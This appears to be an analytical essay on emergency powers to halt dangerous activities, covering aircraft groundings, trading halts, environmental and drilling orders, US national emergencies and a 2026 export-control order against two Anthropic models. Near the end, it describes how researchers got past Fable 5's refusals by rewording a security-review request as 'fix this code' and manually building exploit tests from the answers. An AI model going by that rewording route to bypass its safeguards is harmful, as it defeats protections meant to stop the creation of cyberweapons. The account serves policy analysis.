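The order in the FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019) fills less than two pages. It prohibited only flying the MAX, and it let aircraft already in the air finish their journeys. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, so Boeing was free to work on a solution. The order would last until the FAA's head found that it was no longer necessary to address an emergency, and anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The law also required the FAA to begin a proceeding about the emergency immediately, as the FAA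 (2020) noted when it lifted the ban. That proceeding led to a permanent rule, which the FAA put out for public comment before adopting it.

The FAA had grounded another Boeing model, the 787, in January 2013, after lithium-ion batteries failed on two aircraft belonging to Japanese airlines. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2013) required operators to modify the battery system, "or take other actions", using a method that an FAA manager approved, but no such method existed yet. The directive covered only six US aircraft.

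*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt dangerous systems, divides a grounding into six stages. In both cases, several bodies shared these stages.

| Stage | Boeing 787, 2013 | Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Airlines, after two battery failures | Accident investigators, after two crashes |
| Halt | Japan's two 787 operators, then the FAA | China, the EU and others, then the FAA |
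| Investigation | US and Japanese accident investigators | Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators, with US help |
| Repair | Boeing | Boeing |
| Validation | The FAA | The FAA, with outside experts and foreign regulators |
| Return | The FAA, for US aircraft | The FAA, for US aircraft; other countries decided for themselves |

The FAA could reject the repair at several stages, but Boeing designed it. An automatic function on the MAX, called MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the airflow. One faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), Boeing's new software compares two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS now acts only once each time the sensors detect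 a steep angle, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

FAA pilots and engineers tested the changes over three days in mid-2020. A review board that included experts from the US Air Force and NASA checked the redesign, and regulators from Brazil, Canada and the EU helped evaluate the pilots' procedures and training. The public sent about 230 comments. In its running statements on the MAX, the FAA (2021) repeatedly refused to set a date for the aircraft's return. After it lifted the order on 18 November 2020, airlines still had to install the software, do maintenance work and train their pilots before they could carry passengers.

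The 787 returned to service after just over three months, before investigators knew why its batteries had failed. Boeing and the FAA considered every cause they thought possible, and Boeing proposed three layers of protection: changes to make a cell less likely to fail, insulation to stop a failure from spreading, and a sealed steel box that would vent heat and smoke outside the aircraft. In the directive that let the 787 fly again, the FAA acknowledged that the grounding had been a significant economic burden.

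A columnist for AIN, an aviation news publisher, agreed that the 787 should be grounded but objected to how the FAA had done it. The directive specified no repair, and it was addressed to airlines, which cannot fix a design. In 1979 the FAA had instead grounded the DC-10 by suspending its type certificate, the official approval of an aircraft's design. The objection is a good one, because an order that ends when an official approves an unspecified method gives that official wide discretion, even if he uses it modestly, as with the 787.

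### Trading halts

An exchange can remove that discretion with a rule that sets when trading stops and when it restarts. In the United States, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. Nobody has to judge whether there is an emergency, and the exchange does not set prices afterwards.

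The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. On three of those days the index closed below the level at which trading had stopped, and on the 16th it closed down 12%, close to the second threshold. Nobody can say whether the index would have fallen further without the pauses. They did give traders time to find out what was happening, and the markets reopened each time.

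China introduced a similar scheme at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall stopped it for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening.

The thresholds were probably too close together. After the first halt, investors knew that another fall of two percentage points would keep them from selling until the next day, so they had a reason to sell at once. Economists call this the magnet effect. The Chinese regulator said the scheme had not been the main cause of the fall but had done more harm than good. Investors were also worried about a weakening currency and a slowing economy, so we cannot tell from four days of trading how much of the selling the scheme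 caused.

China's scheme did damage even though it imposed only a pause and left everything else to the market, so even a narrow halt can be harmful. In the earlier comparison of fast and slow orders, the order reduces r, the rate at which harm accumulates. But r may rise before a halt begins if people can see the halt coming.

### Sixty-day orders under the Clean Air Act

Section 303 of the US Clean Air Act lets the EPA ask a federal court to stop pollution that presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment". If a lawsuit would be too slow, the agency can issue its own order, which takes effect immediately. It must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. The order lasts at most 60 days unless the EPA sues before then. If it does, the order continues for 14 more days, or longer if the court allows.

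The EPA used this power in May 2021 against the Limetree Bay refinery on St Croix, in the US Virgin Islands. The refinery had restarted three months earlier after years of disuse, and had since sprayed oil droplets over nearby homes. The EPA ordered it to stop and to bring in independent auditors. The company, already short of money, announced in June that the refinery would stay closed, and filed for bankruptcy in July. The EPA sued just before the 60 days ran out.

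Section 303 lets the EPA issue whatever orders "may be necessary" to protect the public, which could include detailed instructions on how to run a plant. The deadline is a stronger safeguard than this wording, because the agency has to persuade a judge if it wants an order to last more than two months.

### The deepwater-drilling moratorium

An explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers on 20 April 2010 and left an oil well leaking into the sea. An order could not stop the leak, so federal officials directed BP's attempts to seal the well. On 28 May, the Department of the Interior ordered the other deepwater rigs in the Gulf to suspend drilling for six months.

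Companies that served the rigs sued, and on 22 June a federal judge blocked the order in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. As Perez recounts, the judge called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had exploded. The department's safety report also weakened its case by implying that outside engineers endorsed the moratorium, when they had reviewed a draft without it.

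The department withdrew the order and issued another in July. The new order covered rigs based on their equipment rather than the depth of water, but it stopped much the same drilling. The judge held the department in contempt. An appeals court disagreed, because the injunction had covered only the first order. An agency that loses in court can therefore keep its halt in place by rewriting the order.

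The department lifted the second moratorium on 12 October, seven weeks early, but did not approve a new well of the kind it had halted until the end of February 2011. Companies first had to show that they could contain a blowout. Perez cites a law-journal estimate that the Gulf Coast lost about 60,000 jobs and that deepwater permits fell by about 71%. A federal report of September 2010 put the temporary loss at 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. The higher figure is hard to attribute to the moratorium alone, since the spill was also keeping fishing boats in port and tourists off the beaches.

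### What kept the halts narrow

The FAA knew the hazard on both Boeing models, though not at first its cause. For the 787, it could specify what a battery failure must not do to the aircraft and test a repair against that requirement. The Department of the Interior knew much less about the hazard it faced. It knew that one well had blown out, but not which others were likely to, so it stopped them all.

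Forbidding a specific act also helped. Anyone could tell whether an airline was flying a MAX, and the FAA could enforce the ban without directing the airline's staff. An order to operate "safely" would have drawn the FAA into decisions about routes, crews and maintenance.

Boeing could make the repair and had strong reason to hurry. Anthropic also had strong reason to hurry in June 2026, when it built a filter against the bypass that had worried the government. If Boeing had gone bankrupt or failed to find a fix, the FAA would have had to keep the aircraft grounded or find someone else to do the work.

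Boeing also had some idea of what it needed to do, since the aircraft had to meet published design standards. The first drilling moratorium gave rig operators no such target, so an operator with an excellent rig would have had to wait the same six months as one with a poor rig.

These features came more from circumstances than from the law. The statute behind the MAX order lets the head of the FAA issue orders "to meet the emergency" and doesn't list what they may contain. The FAA issued a narrow order because a grounding was enough.

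### Conditions for return as leverage

Whoever decides when an activity may restart can ask for more than a repair. Suppose a halt costs the operator c a day, a legal challenge to one of the conditions would take D days, and meeting that condition would cost K. Even an operator certain to win in court does better to give in whenever

K < cD

The MAX grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion over 616 days, or about $32 million a day. At that rate, Boeing would have saved money by accepting a pointless condition that cost $900 million instead of staying grounded for another 30 days to fight it. A regulator can therefore get an operator to accept such a condition without threatening it, and because the operator has agreed, a court may never examine the condition.

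The FAA's demands spread beyond MCAS. It required airlines to separate some of the wiring that controls the MAX's horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that MCAS moves. It also chose to certify each new MAX itself, a job it normally delegates in part to Boeing. Nothing suggests that the FAA abused its leverage. Both demands concerned the aircraft's safety, and a regulator can hardly ignore a second fault that it notices during a review.

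A later grounding also led to a limit on production. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft. Less than three weeks later it approved inspections that would let them fly again, and announced at the same time that Boeing could not increase its production of any MAX. The aircraft returned within days, but the limit of 38 a month remained until October 2025. Investigators had found that bolts were missing from the panel, so limiting production until quality improved was reasonable. The limit was still a constraint, since Boeing decided how to build each aircraft, but it gave the FAA some control over the size of Boeing's business.

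The St Croix refinery is a clearer example of a regulator asking for too much. A new owner bought it out of bankruptcy and wanted to restart it. In November 2022 the EPA said restarting it would require a permit designed for new or substantially modified plants. Such a permit can involve expensive pollution controls. Eight months later, in July 2023, a federal appeals court sided with the owner, ruling that the agency had no power to require the permit for an existing refinery that had not been modified.

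A condition for resuming an activity can amount to command, as a condition on a bank's licence can. It is hardest to justify when it has little to do with the original danger. If the FAA had required Boeing to replace its finance director before the MAX could fly again, it would have been managing the company. Most demands are less clear-cut, and judging whether they bear on the danger takes technical knowledge that often only the regulator and the operator have.

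### Expertise and slow hazards

Aviation may make halts look easier than they are. The FAA had been certifying aircraft for six decades, and grounding the MAX removed the danger for as long as the planes stayed parked. Perez argues that courts and agencies are least equipped for a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. The MAX case supports his argument, because even with a slow hazard, the FAA took more than four months after the first crash to order a grounding and was the last of the world's main aviation regulators to do so.

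The FAA's expertise was also less useful for deciding to ground the MAX than for judging the repair afterward. The agency had certified the plane with the flaw in it, and other regulators grounded it sooner on less evidence. A regulator without such expertise can still order a halt, but it must then either take the operator's word that the danger is over or keep the halt in place indefinitely.

Automatic rules, like those for stock markets, can act fast enough, but they need a hazard that can be measured continuously and an activity that can stop and restart without much harm. A price index meets the first requirement. Many industrial processes don't meet the second. For example, shutting down a chemical plant in the wrong order can cause the chemical release that the operators are trying to prevent.

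A machine can be dangerous even after it has stopped. In July 2013, a locomotive caught fire on a crude oil train parked overnight on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Firefighters put out the fire and, following railway instructions, left the engine off. The air brakes lost pressure because the engine was no longer supplying them. The train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Canada's transport regulator responded with new rules for leaving trains parked.

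## Why emergency control outlasts the emergency

Boeing lost money every day the 737 MAX was grounded, and the FAA had standards against which to test the repair. Both helped to end the grounding. Many emergency powers have neither that financial pressure nor such standards. On 3 November 2026 the White House renewed a national emergency that Jimmy Carter had declared in 1979, ten days after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. Iran freed the last hostages in January 1981. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) gives two reasons for the renewal: relations with Iran are still not normal, and the two countries are still carrying out the agreements they made in January 1981.

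The agreements do provide some reason to keep the emergency in place. They set up a tribunal in The Hague to settle claims between the two countries, and ending the emergency could disturb the legal basis for handling disputed property. But settling old claims is slow, ordinary legal work, and nobody would declare an emergency to do it today. Officials found a new use for the emergency after its original purpose had gone. The conservatorship of Fannie Mae has lasted partly for a similar reason, because the mortgage market has grown used to it.

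### Ending takes more votes than continuing

National emergencies in the United States once had no end date. In 1973, a Senate committee found that four old ones were still in force, including the banking emergency that Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933 (Little, History.com). Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it. The Act also let Congress end an emergency at any time by a majority vote in both houses, which the president could not veto.

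The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's signature, but that power lasted seven years. In another case, an immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha to stay in the United States, and the House of Representatives had used a statutory power to overrule the decision on its own. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which the president may veto. The reasoning also undermined the National Emergencies Act, so in 1985 Congress amended it to require a resolution that goes to the president for signature. Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep, so the president can continue one with a signature and the support of 34 of the 100 senators.

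On 15 February 2019, President Trump declared an emergency at the southern border after Congress had given him less money for a border wall than he wanted. The House voted to end it by 245 to 182 and the Senate by 59 to 41. Under the 1976 rules, those votes would have ended the emergency in less than a month. But Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Both houses voted to end it again in September, and he vetoed that too. Joe Biden ended it on his first day in office in 2021, and Trump reinstated it on his first day back.

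The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, lists 91 declarations up to June 2026 in *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Congress ended only one of them, the COVID-19 emergency, through a resolution in April 2023. Biden signed the resolution although he had opposed it, and he had already planned to end the emergency a month later.

Congress has also neglected the powers it kept. The Act requires each house to consider every six months whether an emergency should end, and for decades neither did. The Act also sets deadlines for voting on a resolution to end an emergency, which members could have used to force a vote on the emergencies behind new tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. In March 2025 the House prevented this by adopting a rule that no day for the rest of the session would count as a calendar day toward those deadlines.

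About 47 of the 91 emergencies on the Brennan Center's list were still in force in late June 2026. Another 37 had ended or lapsed, and the status of seven was unclear. *National Emergencies, and More from CRS* (Aftergood, 2019) reported an official count of 30 in force in February 2019. Most of the declarations support sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, so these totals overstate the extent of emergency rule in the United States. Presidents use such declarations as ordinary tools of foreign policy, and few Americans notice. The totals also show that the yearly deadline does little on its own to end emergencies.

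### Renewal becomes routine

The yearly renewal can become a formality. According to the Brennan Center, another emergency over Iran, declared in 1995, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because of the timing of the renewal notices. The next notice continued it despite the lapse.

In September 2026 Trump renewed the emergency that George W. Bush had declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* quotes Julie Myers Wood, a former Treasury official, on the sanctions order that Bush issued shortly afterwards. Nobody decided that it should be permanent, she wrote, but letting it lapse was unthinkable and reopening it was difficult, so "it became permanent anyway". Her explanation fits the incentives of officials, who will be blamed if they let a power lapse and an attack follows, but who usually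 face no consequences for renewing it.

The US Energy Department's orders to power plants come up for renewal much more often. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary direct how plants operate during an emergency, such as a sudden shortage of electricity. An order that overrides environmental rules expires after 90 days unless the secretary renews it. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) cites a congressional report that counted 20 events in which the department used section 202(c) between 2000 and June 2025, 11 of them related to weather.

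On 23 May 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay available, eight days before it was due to close. Its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned the closure, and the state and the regional grid operator had approved it, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan coal power plant, set to close more than a year ago* (2026). The Energy Department was exercising command because it made Consumers Energy keep running a plant the company had decided to shut.

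Wright has issued a new order roughly every 90 days since. *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that the seventh runs until 12 February 2027, more than 20 months after the planned closing date. *US DOE issues seventh order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (UA.News, 2026) reports that similar orders have covered seven plants in six states. By 2 April 2026, POWER had counted 43 orders and extensions since May 2025, including some for storms and for Puerto Rico's grid. The last order in that count was number 21 for the year, and the November order for Campbell was number 51. If the numbers run in sequence, the department issued 30 more orders over that period, which brings the total past 70.

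The department argues that Campbell has run regularly when demand was high and that the Arctic cold of early 2026 showed the plant was needed. It could add that a closed plant is hard to reopen once the staff have left, so a mistaken closure may do more lasting harm than a mistaken extension. These are serious arguments about how much spare capacity a grid should have. But regulators had already weighed that question when they approved the closure, and a shortage that may develop over several years leaves them time to reconsider it.

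On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court vacated the first Campbell order, which had expired more than a year earlier. It ruled that the department had not faced an emergency in the legal sense and could not use section 202(c) to keep the plant open past its retirement date. The judges wrote that the department's reading of "emergency" "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute". The department asked the full court to rehear the case and then issued the November order. CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* describes this as defiance, which may be too strong, since an appeals court's ruling normally takes effect only after the court has dealt with a request for rehearing. Still, orders this short can expire long before a court rules on them, and the department can replace each one in the meantime.

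Wright doesn't pay for the renewals either. Consumers Energy expects to seek $303 million for the cost of following the orders through September 2026, and electricity customers across the Midwest will pay most of it.

A short term limits an emergency power only if somebody might refuse to renew it. If every renewal has the same chance q of going through, the power lasts on average for

1 / (1 − q)

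terms. A one-year power with an even chance of renewal lasts two years on average. A 90-day power with a 95% chance lasts about five years, even though it comes up for renewal four times as often. The French Convention's monthly votes on the Committee of Public Safety had the same weakness while its members were afraid to vote no.

### Temporary powers become ordinary law

A government can also end an emergency and keep the powers. On 21 November 1974, bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. Eight days later the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law in the United Kingdom. Police could arrest terrorism suspects and hold them for 48 hours, and the home secretary could add five days without asking a judge. He could also ban people from Great Britain, including some British citizens. The Act was due to expire after six months, but Parliament kept renewing it or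 replacing it with similar temporary acts until the Terrorism Act 2000 made many of the powers permanent. Labour governments introduced both the first Act and the permanent one, although the party had spent years in opposition voting against renewal.

Some powers did disappear. The government let the power to ban people from Great Britain lapse in 1998, and the permanent law required a judge to approve longer detention. The European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 1988 that Britain was holding suspects too long before bringing them to a judge.

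France went through a similar process in less time. Gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris on 13 November 2015, and the government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 law. The interior minister could confine people to their homes, and officials could order searches without a judge's approval. Within weeks the government had put climate activists under house arrest during the UN conference in Paris, arguing that the police were too busy with terrorism to handle protests as well.

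The French government could declare the state of emergency for only 12 days without a vote in parliament, and parliament extended it six times. On 14 July 2016 President François Hollande said he would let it end later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice, killing 86 people, and Hollande announced another extension within hours. The emergency had been in force for eight months and had not prevented the attack, but few politicians would have wanted to argue the next morning for ending it.

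France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, when a new law wrote milder versions of several emergency powers into ordinary law. Officials now needed a judge's approval to search a home, and could confine a suspect to a town but no longer to a house. Parliament set these powers to expire at the end of 2020, extended them, and then made them permanent in July 2021.

Supporters of such laws argue that a lasting threat needs lasting powers, and that parliament can debate a permanent law more carefully than an emergency decree. They have a point, because the French and British laws were both milder in some ways than the emergency versions. But the French law still gave the interior ministry more power than it had before the attacks, and the ministry no longer has to persuade anyone that there is an emergency before using that power.

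### Using old powers for new purposes

A power that remains in law can be used for purposes its authors never considered. In 1917, Congress let the president control financial dealings with the country's enemies in the First World War. Roosevelt cited that act in March 1933 when he closed the country's banks, and Congress approved his decision three days later. In 1971, Richard Nixon declared an emergency over the balance of payments and put a 10% surcharge on many imports. An appeals court later upheld the surcharge under the 1917 act. Nixon lifted the surcharge after four months, but the emergency was one of the four that the Senate committee found still in force in 1973.

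Congress tried to narrow these powers with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It lets the president "regulate" imports, among other things, to deal with an unusual and extraordinary foreign threat. For almost half a century presidents used it mainly for sanctions. In February 2025 Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from Canada, Mexico and China, citing threats that included illegal drugs. In April he used it to put tariffs on almost every trading partner, declaring an emergency over the trade deficit, which the United States had run every year since 1976.

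The Supreme Court ruled six to three against the tariffs on 20 February 2026. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs* (2026) explains that the Court distinguished the power to regulate imports from the power to tax, which the Constitution gives to Congress. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports. He used Nixon's surcharge as a precedent, which illustrates how one expansive use of a power can support the next.

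The ruling did take back a large power, and the president complied by ending those tariffs. But the government had already collected over $130 billion, and it imposed replacement tariffs within hours under another statute, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That statute is stricter, limiting such tariffs to 15% and to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The emergency over the trade deficit also continued, and the Brennan Center's list records that Trump renewed it in March. The justices had decided what the president could do in an emergency, but not whether a trade deficit was one. In the Campbell case, the judges also examined whether an emergency existed, and a ruling on that question threatens every order that depends on the same claim.

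### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

In *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) compared periods with and without a state of emergency in 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. They used ratings of countries' institutions by thousands of experts, collected by the Varieties of Democracy project. A democracy was 59% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. They revised the study as *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), and the 2021 journal version put the increase at 75%. The increase itself therefore seems more certain than its exact size.

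Both figures describe relative risk. If 4% of democracies without an emergency declined in a given year, a 59% increase would bring the rate under an emergency to about 6.4%. More than nine in ten democracies under an emergency would still avoid a decline that year.

Turkey shows how an emergency could lead to a lasting increase in executive power. After a failed coup in July 2016, the government declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. It dismissed more than 100,000 public employees by decree and jailed journalists and opposition politicians. In April 2017, still under the emergency, voters narrowly approved constitutional amendments that greatly increased the president's powers, after a campaign in which the opposition could hardly compete on equal terms.

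But the pattern might also arise if governments already bent on weakening checks declare more emergencies. Suppose that 20 of 100 democracies have such governments. Each of these has a 20% chance of decline and each of the other 80 has a 2% chance, whether or not it declares an emergency. If 14 of the first group and 36 of the second declare one, an average of 3.52 of the 50 countries with an emergency will decline, compared with 2.08 of the 50 without. Decline is then 69% more likely under an emergency, even though emergencies cause none of it.

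Hungary fits this explanation well. The Israel Democracy Institute dates Hungary's rapid slide towards autocracy to 2010, when Viktor Orbán returned to power. His government had rewritten the constitution and weakened the courts years before March 2020, when parliament responded to the pandemic by letting it rule by decree with no fixed end date. Turkey's democracy had also been weakening before the coup attempt.

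Researchers can adjust for wars, coups and economic trouble, which may cause both emergencies and democratic decline, but they can't directly measure a government's intentions. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. Their result supports treating an emergency declaration as a warning sign, but it is weaker evidence that the same government would have behaved better without declaring an emergency.

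Constitutional rules are another useful source of evidence, because politicians usually wrote them long before the emergency in question. The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt have compared these rules across countries. They counted at least 137 countries that were under a state of emergency at some point between 1985 and 2014. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), they found that governments were more likely to declare a state of emergency where the constitution made this easier. This suggests declarations depend on the rules as well as on the danger.

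In related work on natural disasters, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died where emergency rules gave the executive greater advantages, after accounting for the disaster's severity. The result surprised them, and they thought the most likely explanation was that governments were using disasters as a pretext to gain power. Studying disasters reduces the selection problem, because no government chooses when an earthquake happens, but doesn't remove it. Countries that give presidents sweeping powers may differ in other ways, such as how well they enforce building codes.

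People may also blame emergency powers for damage that has other causes. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, tentatively concludes that terrorism is more likely to weaken a democracy through the growth of a repressive state apparatus or through populist politics than through emergency powers. If that is right, a government could end an emergency on time and still keep the larger police and intelligence agencies it had built.

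### Ratchet or rollback

The economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known argument that emergency powers never fully go away. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), he studied the growth of American government, especially during the two world wars and the Depression. Government expanded sharply in each crisis and shrank afterwards, but it stayed larger than the earlier trend would have predicted, a pattern he called a ratchet. Some agencies and taxes survived, courts accepted new precedents, and the public got used to a larger government, all of which made the next expansion easier. The long use of the 1917 act is a good example.

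Posner and Vermeule reject the ratchet as a general account of civil liberties. In *Terror in the Balance* they point out that the United States gave up many of its harshest emergency measures, including the suspension of habeas corpus in the Civil War and the internment of Japanese Americans in the Second World War. Americans have more civil liberties today than two centuries ago, despite the emergencies in between. They also ask why emergency powers should only grow. A public that supports new powers when it is frightened can demand that the government give them up when it is calm, and Congress did roughly that in the 1970s.

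The claim that emergency powers ratchet upward needs a mechanism, and the history of the National Emergencies Act supplies one. Since *Chadha*, a president can start or renew an emergency alone, while Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end it over his veto, so a majority may not be enough even after the crisis has passed. But the Supreme Court's rulings on Guantánamo and tariffs are hard to reconcile with City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, by the former federal judge Michael McConnell, which presents executive power as having only expanded since September 2001.

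The two sides also measure different things. Higgs looked mostly at the government's control over the economy, and Posner and Vermeule at detention, surveillance and speech. Both could be right if governments release prisoners after a war but keep the wartime agencies and taxes.

To settle the dispute, researchers would need a list of emergencies chosen without regard to how they ended, including floods and short strikes as well as famous wars. For each one, they would record every power the government gained, when it lost that power, and whether a later law brought it back. They would then compare the government's powers ten years later with those of governments in similar countries that had no emergency, because governments may gain power over time anyway. If Higgs's thesis is right, the governments that went through an emergency should still have more power. *Emergency powers in democratic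 states* (Rooney, 2019) compiles the formal emergency rules of all democracies from 1800 to 2012. This dataset covers what governments were allowed to do, so researchers would still have to find out which powers they used and kept.

The Brennan Center's list of national emergencies allows a rough version of this test for the United States. Of the 30 emergencies that began before the end of January 2001, 12 lasted at least ten years, compared with 22 of the 26 that began between then and the end of 2015. By this measure, American emergencies have become much more persistent, even though the rules for ending them did not change between the two periods. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the change, because several early emergencies ended only when a president replaced them with new ones on the same subject, such as export controls. Most emergencies in both groups concern sanctions, so the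 comparison is better evidence about how presidents conduct foreign policy than about powers over people at home.

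## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, "until further notice". The restriction lasted 18 days, whereas presidents have kept some national emergencies going for decades. No deadline forced the department to lift the restriction. It did so after Anthropic built a new safeguard and promised the government a larger part in testing future models.

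### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had warned the government of the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

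Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, raised the alarm after its researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon called officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. It is unclear why Amazon was looking for one. Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe a stress test whose consequences were almost accidental. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, cites an anonymous source who says the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.

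Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and appears to be the only outside expert who has read it. She says the researchers took code with known or deliberately planted flaws and asked Fable to review it for security problems. When Fable refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic says that in one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

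Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government called again and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. This deadline came before the export-control order and was not part of any formal order, though the two are often linked. A Politico account relayed by Digital Today instead describes a request to withdraw the models within 24 hours, and says that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took an hour and a quarter to come to the phone.

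According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. It required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign country or foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, and Fable was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

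The Commerce Department probably expected this. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report of a call that evening between Amodei and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Amodei said the letter meant Anthropic could not have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If the report is right, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to cut off Americans too, though export-control law gave him no obvious power to order that directly.

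### The legal basis

The government has not published the letter, but Bloomberg printed it on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* It was an "is informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters take effect without the public notice and comment that a new regulation normally requires. The department sent one to the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022 over sales to China and Russia.

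Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods and technology that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick cited that danger, naming China and Russia, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the letter did not explain what military intelligence services might do with the models, and it applied equally to Canadians and Russians, whether or not they had ties to military intelligence.

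It is also doubtful that using Fable counts as an export. A user abroad sends a question and receives an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

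The department's best reply is probably that a model's answers can reveal the technology behind it. In distillation, developers train a rival model on millions of a stronger model's answers, and Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. According to Harvard Law Review, this argument probably wouldn't persuade a court. Programmers can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, but the rules don't treat showing someone the program as releasing its source code. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests that the answers themselves might count as controlled technology if they help someone build cyberweapons. But the letter restricted the models and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

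Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. thezvi thinks it would probably have won, but that suing would have ended hopes of a settlement with the White House. Boeing would have faced a similar choice if it had wanted to fight a condition for the 737 MAX's return. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the order.

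### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order giving officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for AI developers, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models.

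The Commerce Department's order did not legally break this promise, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 itself authorises, and section 5 preserves any power an agency already has under other laws. But a developer reading the executive order on 5 June would hardly have expected one of its models to need a licence a week later.

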